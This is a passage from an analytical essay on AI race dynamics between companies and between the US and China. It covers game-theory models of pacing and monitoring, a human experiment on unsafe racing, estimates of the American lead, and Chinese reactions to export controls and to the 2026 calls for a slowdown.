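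At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. With the growth rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time. If the hazard is 0.7, the maximum is about 0.20. If one unit is a year, these are roughly seven months and ten weeks. The numbers are only illustrative, but the lower the hazard, the faster the companies must be able to catch each other cheating.

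Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, follow their work from within. This would shorten the delay before each company learns of the other's progress, so each would have less to fear from the other's hidden models. In the earlier model, disclosure can make a race more dangerous because a team that learns its rival is close can only cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can also respond to a rival's restraint by holding back itself, provided it can see that restraint.

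Faster detection does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops cannot start again, and the danger ends when both have stopped. A company learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, both companies can keep racing forever, which makes disaster certain, because whoever stops first loses ground for a long time before the other notices. In one example, this can happen when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

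Fudenberg and Koh then add doubt about the rival. Each company thinks there is some chance that the other is what they call a "crazy type", which will never stop whatever happens. For their example numbers and an average delay of 2, three outcomes are possible:

- If a company puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational companies may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects.
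- Above about 17%, endless racing between two rational companies is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and it becomes less likely as trust grows.

These thresholds are low because the example makes racing extremely dangerous. The effect of faster news is more surprising. Suppose each company puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 units of time on average, the two can agree to stop at once. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because the wait to see whether the rival really stops is now short enough to tempt both companies. If it takes less than 0.56, it can be worth stopping first, since a rational rival will soon see this and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore prevent an agreement to stop, even where a larger improvement would have preserved it.

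Monitoring may also have to improve for an agreement to last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a pause between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. With more computing power, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner. Its rival then has less time to respond, so monitoring has to be closer. Once monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating, the pause collapses. In the paper's example, voluntary cooperation can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes cooperation unsustainable from the start. Mutual trust at the start of a pause would be a poor guide to how long the pause could last.

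All these competitors can only race, slow down or stop. They cannot attack each other's projects, as some proposals for deterring a rival envisage.

### An experiment with human players

There is little direct evidence on whether people respond to a rival as the models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and told each to play a company competing with another to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved a player forward by 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved a player forward by 1.5.

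Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

At the end of the game, a player who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in it. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds would have a 30% chance of losing all their earnings.

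The expected earnings from playing the same move throughout a nine-round race, the average length, show what the players faced.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

If players had to make the same move in every round, racing would be best in the 10% group whatever the rival did, while the other two groups would face a trust dilemma. But players could mix their moves, and against a rival who always played Safe, playing Unsafe in one round out of nine won the whole prize at little risk. Even in the 90% group, this would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for always playing Safe. The game therefore rewarded players who took slightly more risk than their rival.

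Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But players in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and their choices between gambles did not significantly predict their play in the race.

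The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results had not matched their model. Players in this group chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. One figure caption has this reversed, but the test statistics and the regressions both show more risk-taking in the 10% group. So players did respond to a large difference in danger, although the difference in their choices was no longer significant in the main regressions, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards.

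The better-known results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after seeing their hypotheses fail. In these regressions, the strongest predictor of Unsafe play was the opponent choosing Unsafe in the previous round, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the fullest version. For a player who had just played Safe and otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, the opponent's Unsafe choice would raise that chance to about 65%.

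The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives Unsafe play, is weaker. Being a step further ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), but only when both players had just played Safe. This effect was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). If a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The simpler regressions, which estimate a single effect of position, also associate being ahead with more Unsafe play, contrary to the title, but that effect is not clearly different from zero.

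Even the evidence that players respond to their opponent is weaker than it first appears. Fernández Domingos and Han also registered a different regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, and there the coefficient for the opponent's previous choice falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Two players who both tend to choose Unsafe will appear to copy each other even if neither is paying attention, so part of the larger estimate from the other regression may reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions within them. But a pair may have become reckless because its members provoked each other early on, and the registered regression could hide some of that effect. They acknowledge that the associations do not show that one choice caused the next.

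They also built a model in which players copy successful strategies. Some strategies always play Safe or always play Unsafe, while others start with one of the two and then repeat the opponent's last move. When selection is strong, always playing Unsafe wins at 10% risk. At 60% the best strategy starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent, and at 90% it starts with Safe and then copies. These results match the broad pattern of the data. But in the version that fits best, success has little effect on which strategies players copy. A player comparing two strategies picks the one that earns 10 units more only about 52% of the time. The model leaves much of what people did in the experiment unexplained.

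### What two players with private risks cannot show

The experiment is about imitation under competition. Its players could see the opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position, so they could misperceive only what the opponent would do next. They did not have to decide whether a build-up was defensive or whether a rival was hiding its best work, the two things that make AI races hard to judge.

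In the experiment, a player who chose Unsafe also endangered only their own earnings, whereas in the models above a disaster caused by one competitor ruins all of them. People who know that a rival's recklessness could destroy them might try harder to reassure that rival, or might give up on safety because their own caution cannot save them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Two players who both chose Unsafe also earned more in each round than two who both chose Safe, so they had less reason to cooperate than companies facing a shared disaster would.

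With only two players, nobody could form a coalition, rely on a third player's caution or mistake one rival's behaviour for another's. The participants were volunteers from an online recruitment site, 44% of them from South Africa, and only 340 of the 471 people recruited finished. They decided alone and within two minutes, whereas executives and officials answer to boards, voters and colleagues who may argue with them.

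Some later studies change one of these features. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same race and payoffs with language models as the players, and adds a version with more than two companies. Frontier models followed more extreme policies than people did, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for human decision-makers. The difference also matters if companies or governments begin to take strategic advice from these models.

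Simulation games, in which people act out the parts of governments and companies, can include several rivals, secret projects and arguments within a team. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2025) discusses lessons from running such games. These games come closer to the situations that Kennedy's advisers or Perroots faced. But players change many things at once between sessions, so when a race breaks out, the designer cannot tell whether it would have happened if the players had known more about each other.

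## How Washington reads China's progress in AI

Unlike the players in the racing experiment, American officials cannot see exactly how far ahead or behind their rival is. They can test the models that Chinese companies release, an advantage the missile estimators of 1958 lacked, but they disagree about how far behind China is, what it wants from AI and how large a lead would let the United States slow down.

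### From AlphaGo to DeepSeek

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a Google program, beat China's top player at the board game Go. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese commentators call the defeat a "Sputnik moment", so the plan, which Americans often cite as proof of Chinese ambition, was partly a response to an American success.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, recommended funding "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commissioners wanted long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and a military priority rating for their supplies. Their definition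 of AGI combined two different standards, being at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and surpassing the sharpest minds at every task.

The commissioners presented their evidence in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). They cited the 2017 plan, a 2024 initiative called "AI+" to spread AI through the economy, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014, and a target of raising national computing power by half in two years. According to InformationWeek's *The New Cold War*, they also cited rankings of language models. The top four models were American in April 2024, but by June only the top two were, and the next five were Chinese.

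This evidence shows that China wanted to catch up, but not that it had a programme to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The commissioners had received classified briefings and may have known more than they could publish, but the briefing topics they listed did not include AI. Their chapter also gave reasons for calm. It said that the United States led in chips, computing power and models, that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced chips, and that most of the state's investment funds had fallen short of their goals.

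Two months later, in January 2025, the alarm seemed justified when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1. The model nearly matched OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost, according to *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times. A Sinica Podcast discussion of why the release caught so many Americans off guard raised the old stereotype of the Chinese as copycats. People who hold that stereotype will underestimate a rival until it surprises them, and may then overcorrect, as American estimators did after the Soviet atomic bomb and Sputnik.

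The case against regulating AI was older than DeepSeek, but it became easier to make after its release. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that in March OpenAI warned the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China.

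DeepSeek, however, was poor evidence of a state-led race. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded it largely through his hedge fund, without relying heavily on state support. Anyone who took R1 as the product of the 2017 plan made the error Jervis described of seeing a rival as more unified than it is. Beijing embraced the company only after R1's release. Premier Li Qiang told officials that China finally had a model it could be proud of, and President Xi Jinping met Liang and other executives a month after the release.

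In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, said that China was going to win the AI race, and then softened the remark. Semafor reported soon afterwards that Goldman Sachs expected China's top technology companies to spend more than $70 billion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026. American companies were planning to spend about $490 billion, roughly seven times as much.

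### What Beijing wants

Beijing at first responded cautiously to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Regulators restricted deepfakes and at one point made each company prepare as many as 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were safe. They mainly wanted to control information, so the rules are weak evidence of how China would handle a dangerous superintelligence, but they show that Beijing will hold back its own companies when it sees a reason to. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* observed that many American discussions, including some with staff at frontier developers, still start from the premise that China will never slow down.

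Beijing changed its approach to AI in the spring of 2024. Many Chinese companies were so far behind that they built on Llama, a free model from the American company Meta, and the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports a few months earlier. One leading Chinese company told the Wall Street Journal that ten government agencies had contacted it in a single month to urge action on domestic models. Regulators simplified their safety reviews after executives lobbied them, and local governments offered cheap computing power.

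The timing fits the spiral model, since American restrictions came before the Chinese push that alarmed Washington further. But the restrictions may not have caused the push, because China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead in AI and would probably have wanted better models anyway. Paul Triolo, a former American government analyst, told the newspaper that the arms race was becoming "a self-fulfilling prophecy", with neither side able to trust the other to observe limits.

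A government can push hard to catch up in AI without trying to build superintelligence. Some evidence suggests that China has the larger ambition. Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, have said their companies are working towards AGI, and Xi told the executives he met in 2025 to concentrate on AI because it could determine how well China competes. But Selina Xu, a guest on a podcast summarised in StationLM's *Your Undivided Attention*, said Chinese companies "aren't trying to build AGI" and want to make a profit. Another guest, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, said most decisions are too detailed for Xi to be involved in.

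The podcast also pointed to how China uses its chips, which is a better test of its aims than anyone's statements. A government with a few million advanced chips that wanted its own Manhattan Project would probably concentrate them rather than tell local officials across the country to put AI to use. Publishing a plan or subsidising chip factories makes sense whether a government wants such a project or economic growth, so neither act shows which it wants. Spreading scarce chips across the economy makes much more sense if it wants growth.

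This is good evidence against a secret state project, but weaker evidence against a race. In the United States, too, private companies with commercial products are running the race towards superintelligence, and no government planned it. Chinese companies could do the same while officials concentrate on factories and hospitals. Helberg's claim would then be wrong about the Chinese state but partly right about some Chinese laboratories.

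Washington also has trouble telling Chinese civilian technology from military technology. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) traces this difficulty partly to the technology and partly to China's organisation, in which companies are subordinate to the state and civilian industry is closely tied to the armed forces. The United States used to approve exports for civilian users and refuse those that would significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As officials found it harder to separate the two, they moved towards country-wide limits, including the chip controls of October 2022. Kot studied only one case and warns against reading too much into it. But if the argument is right, China sits in the top row of Jervis's table, where a peaceful state and an aggressive one look the same from outside.

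### Two per cent or thirteen months

Estimates of the American lead range from almost nothing to more than a year, mostly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate measures | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the best American and Chinese models | A gap of 2 to 3% | Unreleased models, and often the hardest tasks |
| Time that Chinese models trail the best American ones, by release date | About 7 months | The months that American companies keep models to themselves |
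| Computing power of the leading laboratories | 16 to 1, worth about 13 months | What China learns from American models |
| Cost of use | About a fifth of the American price for 75% of the engineering tasks tracked | The other 25% |

The smallest figures for the gap come from benchmark scores. Abiri reports that it fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and infers that any lead gained by abandoning safety rules would soon vanish. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the gap "has narrowed to just 2.7 percent", citing the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index. Abiri's 2% came from the previous year's edition, so if the two figures are comparable, the gap had widened slightly.

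A percentage gap also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a test has 90 routine tasks and 10 hard ones. An American model and a Chinese model both do all the routine tasks, but the American model does 8 of the hard ones and the Chinese model does 5. Their scores are 98 and 95, a gap of about 3%, although the American model does 60% more of the hard tasks. Someone buying office software can reasonably ignore this difference, but it should matter to someone worried about cyberattacks or automated AI research. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures consistent with this pattern. Chinese models can handle about three-quarters of the engineering tasks that one firm tracks, at much lower cost, but American models keep their advantage on the most complex work.

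Some Chinese developers think the scores overstate their progress. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, argued at a summit that the gap with American models was widening, according to a podcast summary on Stellar Moments. He said Chinese companies can feel good about their models because they compare them with other open-weight models, while the strongest American models stay closed. A founder who wants money and chips has a reason to emphasise how far behind he is, but he also has a reason not to, because he has to sell his models.

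Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. An essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often hold their best models for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out. The essay therefore adds about two months, which puts the American lead at about nine.

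The essay also discusses how far behind China would be if it couldn't follow American work closely. It calls this following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. One form of drafting is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese laboratories can also buy older training data at a discount, read about methods that others have already shown to work, or steal secrets.

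The estimate without drafting relies on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates from limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 months of that lead. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch observes. ChinaTalk summarizes the gap as 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 months without drafting.

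The agreement between the two methods is encouraging but not a strong check, because evidence about distillation is scarce and the computing figures are rough. The essay estimates that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only part of it.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, kept hearing in Washington that the United States should widen its lead so that it would have room to slow down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She writes that, judging from American policy, the answer is always "the larger, the better". A country that follows that rule will never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

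Qian thinks that this is mainly a psychological problem. In her view Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, raw resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the general picture. She works through the advantages they most often mention:

- **Talent.** A few well-known researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
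- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same Western internet. Recent gains also depend more on specialised data, and Chinese laboratories still buy some of theirs.

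Her criticism applies more to the commission's recommendation than to its chapter. The commissioners checked Huawei's claims about its AI chips against independent analysis and found them inflated. They also called China's results in AI mixed, but still recommended a Manhattan Project.

Officials could answer Qian's question if they first decided how much to slow down and for how long. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their present pace, the United States would lose one month of its lead every two months. A seven-month lead would last 14 months, but if the true lead were only four months, it would last eight. A government that wanted a year at half speed would need a six-month lead plus a margin for error.

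This calculation assumes that a month's lead always matters equally, which security hawks have good reason to doubt. If AI began to develop its own successors, the first country to reach that point might pull away, and being a few months behind could matter more than being years behind does now. No current benchmark would show that this was about to happen. The same argument applies equally to an AI that its makers cannot control, so it is also a reason to fear a reckless American win.

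Distillation gives the hawks a second argument, because it shows that China can stay close to the leader without matching its spending. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said in February 2026 that Chinese companies had drawn about 16 million exchanges from its models. MiniMax, which focused on coding agents, accounted for roughly 13 million of these. In September Anthropic described a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Coding is also the skill that automated AI research and cyberattacks most require, so China may be closest to the leader in the area where that is most dangerous. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects them to find workarounds.

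Theft could do more damage than distillation. A spy who copied the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of the best US model could erase most of the American lead at once.

Hidden progress is less of a worry for commercial models, because the evidence suggests that American companies hold back more of their progress than Chinese companies do. Military systems are harder to judge. The commissioners noted that national security probably needs only a fraction of the computing power that commercial AI does, so a chip shortage that severely limits Chinese companies might not limit the Chinese army. General Groves reasoned similarly about German factories in 1944. He was wrong, but officials will find it hard to stop looking for hidden progress when they believe a single mistake would be unacceptable.

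These replies justify tighter security at American laboratories more clearly than they justify greater speed. If China can copy what American companies build, faster American progress also gives China better models to copy.

### Who gains from each reading

Each camp in Washington has a view of China that supports what it already wants.

| Group | Convenient view of China | What the group gains |
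|---|---|---|
| Security hawks | Close behind and racing for AGI | Export controls and money for a national AI programme |
| Chip exporters | Able to catch up with or without American chips | A case for selling to China |
| Opponents of regulation | Ready to overtake if America pauses | A case against safety rules |
| Advocates of safety rules | Well behind and mostly interested in applications | Time for testing and regulation |

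Some people belong to two camps. Amodei of Anthropic wants the industry to slow down, and he wants tighter export controls so that the American lead is large enough to allow it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused him of seeking rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. Huang's warning that China would win suited his company, which export controls keep out of a large market. Goldman Sachs gave exporters another argument by predicting that Chinese companies would begin to shift their spending from foreign chips to Chinese ones. Helberg was advising the chief executive of Palantir, a software company, when he voted for a programme to fund AI companies.

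Reassuring estimates deserve the same skepticism. Qian and the ChinaTalk essay both argue that the United States has room to slow down, and both conclude that its lead is comfortable. But having an interest in a conclusion does not make it false, as the Army and Navy's low forecast of Soviet missiles showed.

Even agreement on the size of the gap would not settle policy. Abiri takes a narrow gap as proof that racing without rules gains little, because rivals catch up within months, while opponents of regulation take it as proof that there isn't a month to spare. In June 2026 Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played clips of two members of Trump's cabinet. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that China was "trailing substantially", and Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said that the United States could not lose "the AI arms race". Both statements can be true, but a substantial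 lead had evidently not made the administration feel safe.

### Trump refuses to slow down

Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, and the heads of several rival companies backed him. Trump rejected the call the next day, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that he accepted some regulation might be necessary but named none, and that he blamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen".

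He went further on 14 September. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Huang, who was speaking at a conference, and said that robots were not going to take over the world. On social media he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

Trump did not claim that China was ahead or about to be, so correcting his estimate of the gap might not change his mind. If he believes the danger is a hoax, he sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, proof that China would stop too would not change his mind, but proof of the danger might. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, based his argument more directly on China, saying on 22 September that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge. Chinese commentators concluded that supporters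 and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to hold China back.

Johnson assumes that Chinese companies would keep their pace if American ones slowed. The ChinaTalk essay disputes this, arguing that China's pace depends partly on having American work to follow. According to the essay, the United States would lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research.

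If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, the Institute for Progress's figures roughly imply that their computing advantage would fall from 16 to 1 to 8 to 1, and the lead it supports from 13 months to just under 10. If distillation still let Chinese laboratories recover 6.5 months, the American lead would be a little over three months. If it let them recover half the lead, almost five months would remain. If American laboratories gave up three-quarters of their computing power, they would have no lead under the first assumption and about three months under the second. The forecast therefore depends on how distillation works when the leader slows down, which nobody has observed.

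The other kind of slowdown would let companies keep building but make them test new models for longer before release. If drafting is worth about six months to China and American companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The author expects the true gap to hold steady or widen. American companies would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors. The benefit would depend on protecting the unreleased models, which thieves would have more reason to steal.

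A release delay would also distort the evidence that Washington uses. Epoch's estimate compares models by their public release dates. If American companies held their models back six months longer, a seven-month gap could at first appear to shrink to about one month, even though their best models were still as far ahead. Officials who watched only public models could then mistake the effect of this safety measure for a Chinese breakthrough.

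## How Beijing reads American limits and calls to slow down

American politicians argue about whether China would slow down if the United States did. Many Chinese officials and engineers doubt that the Americans who ask for limits want those limits to bind both countries equally. Their doubt predates the calls to slow down. On 7 October 2022, the US government barred unlicensed sales to China of the most advanced chips and equipment for making them.

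### Security measure or containment

The chips that run chatbots can also help design weapons. American officials described the controls as narrow, a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict limits on a few technologies and open trade in the rest.

Chinese officials call the policy containment, an attempt to keep China from becoming an equal. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian (2025), a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, groups the chip controls with investment screening, blacklists of Chinese companies and Washington's declared aim of "winning the AI race". Xiao writes that Chinese observers see all of these as efforts to preserve American hegemony and deny China its right to technological progress.

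The two accounts predict different conduct, so Beijing could have checked them against what Washington did.

| What Beijing could watch | Narrow security measure | Containment | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit on chip performance | Stays at the level that matters for weapons | Moves so that China always remains behind | Cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for some buyers, while Trump wanted to sell China only less advanced chips |
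| Treatment of civilian buyers | They can buy after showing what the chips are for | They cannot buy whatever they show | Licensed some sales, then restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026 |
| The stated aim | Stop particular uses | Keep China behind in general | Stated both |

The licences count against the strongest version of the Chinese account, since a government determined to cripple Chinese AI would not have allowed any sales of the H200. But a government trying to preserve its lead would also sell chips that are always a step behind. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 17 November 2026 that Washington had stretched the idea of national security too far, and accused it of "economic coercion".

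Beijing probably learned more about American aims from what officials said than from the rules themselves. Suppose that in 2022 a Chinese analyst thought it equally likely that Washington was set on containing China and that it was worried only about weapons. A government set on containment would impose country-wide limits 95% of the time. A government worried only about weapons might do so 70% of the time, because it could not tell civilian buyers from military ones. The rules alone would raise the analyst's estimate of the chance of containment from 50% to only 58%. But three weeks before the rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States must keep the largest possible lead in advanced chips. If a government set on containment were three times as likely to say this as one worried only about weapons, the estimate would rise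 to 80%.

A statement that alarms a rival is riskier to make than a reassuring one, so it is better evidence. But Sullivan was also speaking to an American audience that rewards toughness on China, so the factor of three may be too high.

He could also have answered that the two accounts describe the same policy. If a technology is useful for nearly every weapon, a government may honestly believe that its safety depends on a large general lead. Pursuing that lead will contain its rival, whatever the motive. The two governments would still disagree even if each understood the other perfectly, as Glaser's version of the security dilemma allows.

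Washington had a similar problem in judging Chinese complaints. A country that wanted chips only for civilian use could have offered to let inspectors see how it used them, giving up some secrecy. Weak demand for the licensed chips is less informative. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was building its own supply. A government would do this whether it wanted independence for military reasons or feared that Washington would cut it off again.

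### Geneva, and an agreement in Peru

In November 2023 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and approved talks on the dangers of AI. According to a May 2026 Los Angeles Times report citing four people who attended the talks, a large American delegation arrived in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

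Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". From Beijing's perspective, the Americans were asking China to discuss a danger at the frontier of AI while using chip controls to keep China from reaching that frontier. Another possible explanation, which Sullivan also gave, is that the Chinese delegates thought the danger was remote because Chinese companies were mostly using AI in factories and services.

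Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was ever uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He points out that leading Chinese researchers complain openly about their lack of computing power. He thinks China is behind because it cannot keep up, and that its officials' indifference in Geneva was partly a pose.

American officials also worry that China would use a deal to gain an advantage. They now believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its agreement with the Obama administration on cyberattacks both put American companies at a disadvantage. Some expect Beijing to plead that it is behind in AI and ask for concessions, so a Chinese delegate who truthfully says that China is behind will sound to them as though he is bargaining.

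Yet in November 2024, six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". Xiao cites the agreement as a precedent showing that rivals can still agree on dangers to everyone's survival.

The two governments could agree to the promise because it left their relative positions unchanged. It applied to both equally, took no chips or models from either and required no inspection. It is weak evidence of either side's intentions, because even an aggressive government would want its own leaders to decide when to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers only that final decision and not the systems that warn of an attack, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. An officer in Petrov's position in 1983 would still judge for himself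 whether a warning was real, but the warning could come from an AI.

### "Slow down" from the country in front

When Amodei, Altman and other American executives called for pacing in September 2026, many Chinese engineers were sceptical and some were indignant. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, collected their reactions. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, had written on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, that people who already have resources can withstand a pause but people still building their careers cannot. He argued that a general pause would close the frontier before newer companies could compete there. Lin Junyang, who used to lead Qwen research, told American executives to stop pretending that they needed permission to act. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why the Americans always got to define the game and then change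 its rules.

The state tabloid Global Times accused Amodei of proposing a silent cold war over AI, in which technological barriers and regulation would extend the American lead and shut China out of global governance. In an article the same day, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main arena of great-power rivalry but also asked for global rules to manage its dangers.

Amodei's essay gave Chinese readers good grounds for suspicion. Besides pacing, he asked Washington to tighten chip controls and to act against distillation and the theft of models. He stated the purpose openly, predicting that these measures would slow China's progress enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. From Beijing, he seemed to be proposing that China slow down more than the United States, which would slow down only a little.

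A slowdown without those measures could also favour the leader, depending on its form. If Chinese laboratories are seven months behind at present speeds, a rule that halved everyone's speed would keep them behind, and they would need 14 months to reach today's American level. A cap on model capability would let them catch up in seven months if American companies were already at the cap. Zhang's objection is therefore sound against a speed limit but weak against a cap. Tighter chip controls would delay the Chinese laboratories under either rule.

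There are also reasons to doubt that the calls were a ploy. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for China or his American competitors, which was unnecessary if the company only wanted to hobble foreign rivals. Trump rejected a slowdown the next day, so the proposal was not American government policy. The Chinese critics also have interests at stake. Anthropic accuses Alibaba and MiniMax, which employ Zhang and He, of distilling its models, so a crackdown would hurt both companies.

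The Chinese reading is therefore well supported as an account of what the whole package would do to China, but much less so as an account of why Amodei wanted American companies to slow down. He could have tested the difference by offering a slowdown on terms that did not depend on a longer lead. But he believes the lead is what makes slowing down safe, so he would have had to give up part of his argument to be believed.

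Chinese scepticism about the danger is another possible cause, which more generous terms would not remove. Zhipu said on 13 September that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) and would spend 60% of it on its next model and on a system that could train itself entirely. That month, Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and engineers from ByteDance submitted a paper laying out five stages towards AI that improves its own code. Zhipu's plans and the paper make it harder to believe that Chinese laboratories care only about applications. They also suggest that some Chinese researchers see automated AI research as a goal just as some American executives have begun to fear it.

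Before the September dispute, Xiao had described the rivalry as a security dilemma, citing Herz. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) bases its argument on two ideas of trust. Western governments, Xiao writes, think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more often believe trust must exist before cooperation begins. If Xiao is right, Beijing may see an American offer of mutual inspection, which Americans mean as a substitute for trust, as a demand to expose secrets to an adversary.

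This is a broad claim about a whole diplomatic culture, and the nuclear statement is some evidence against it, since the two governments reached that agreement despite trusting each other very little. Xiao's account is also uneven, because it details American restrictions but presents Chinese industrial plans mainly as things that made Washington nervous. Neither problem undermines Xiao's practical proposal for exchanges about accidents and system failures, which would aim to reduce miscalculation and would not require the two sides to trust each other first.

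### Restraint that Moscow did not believe

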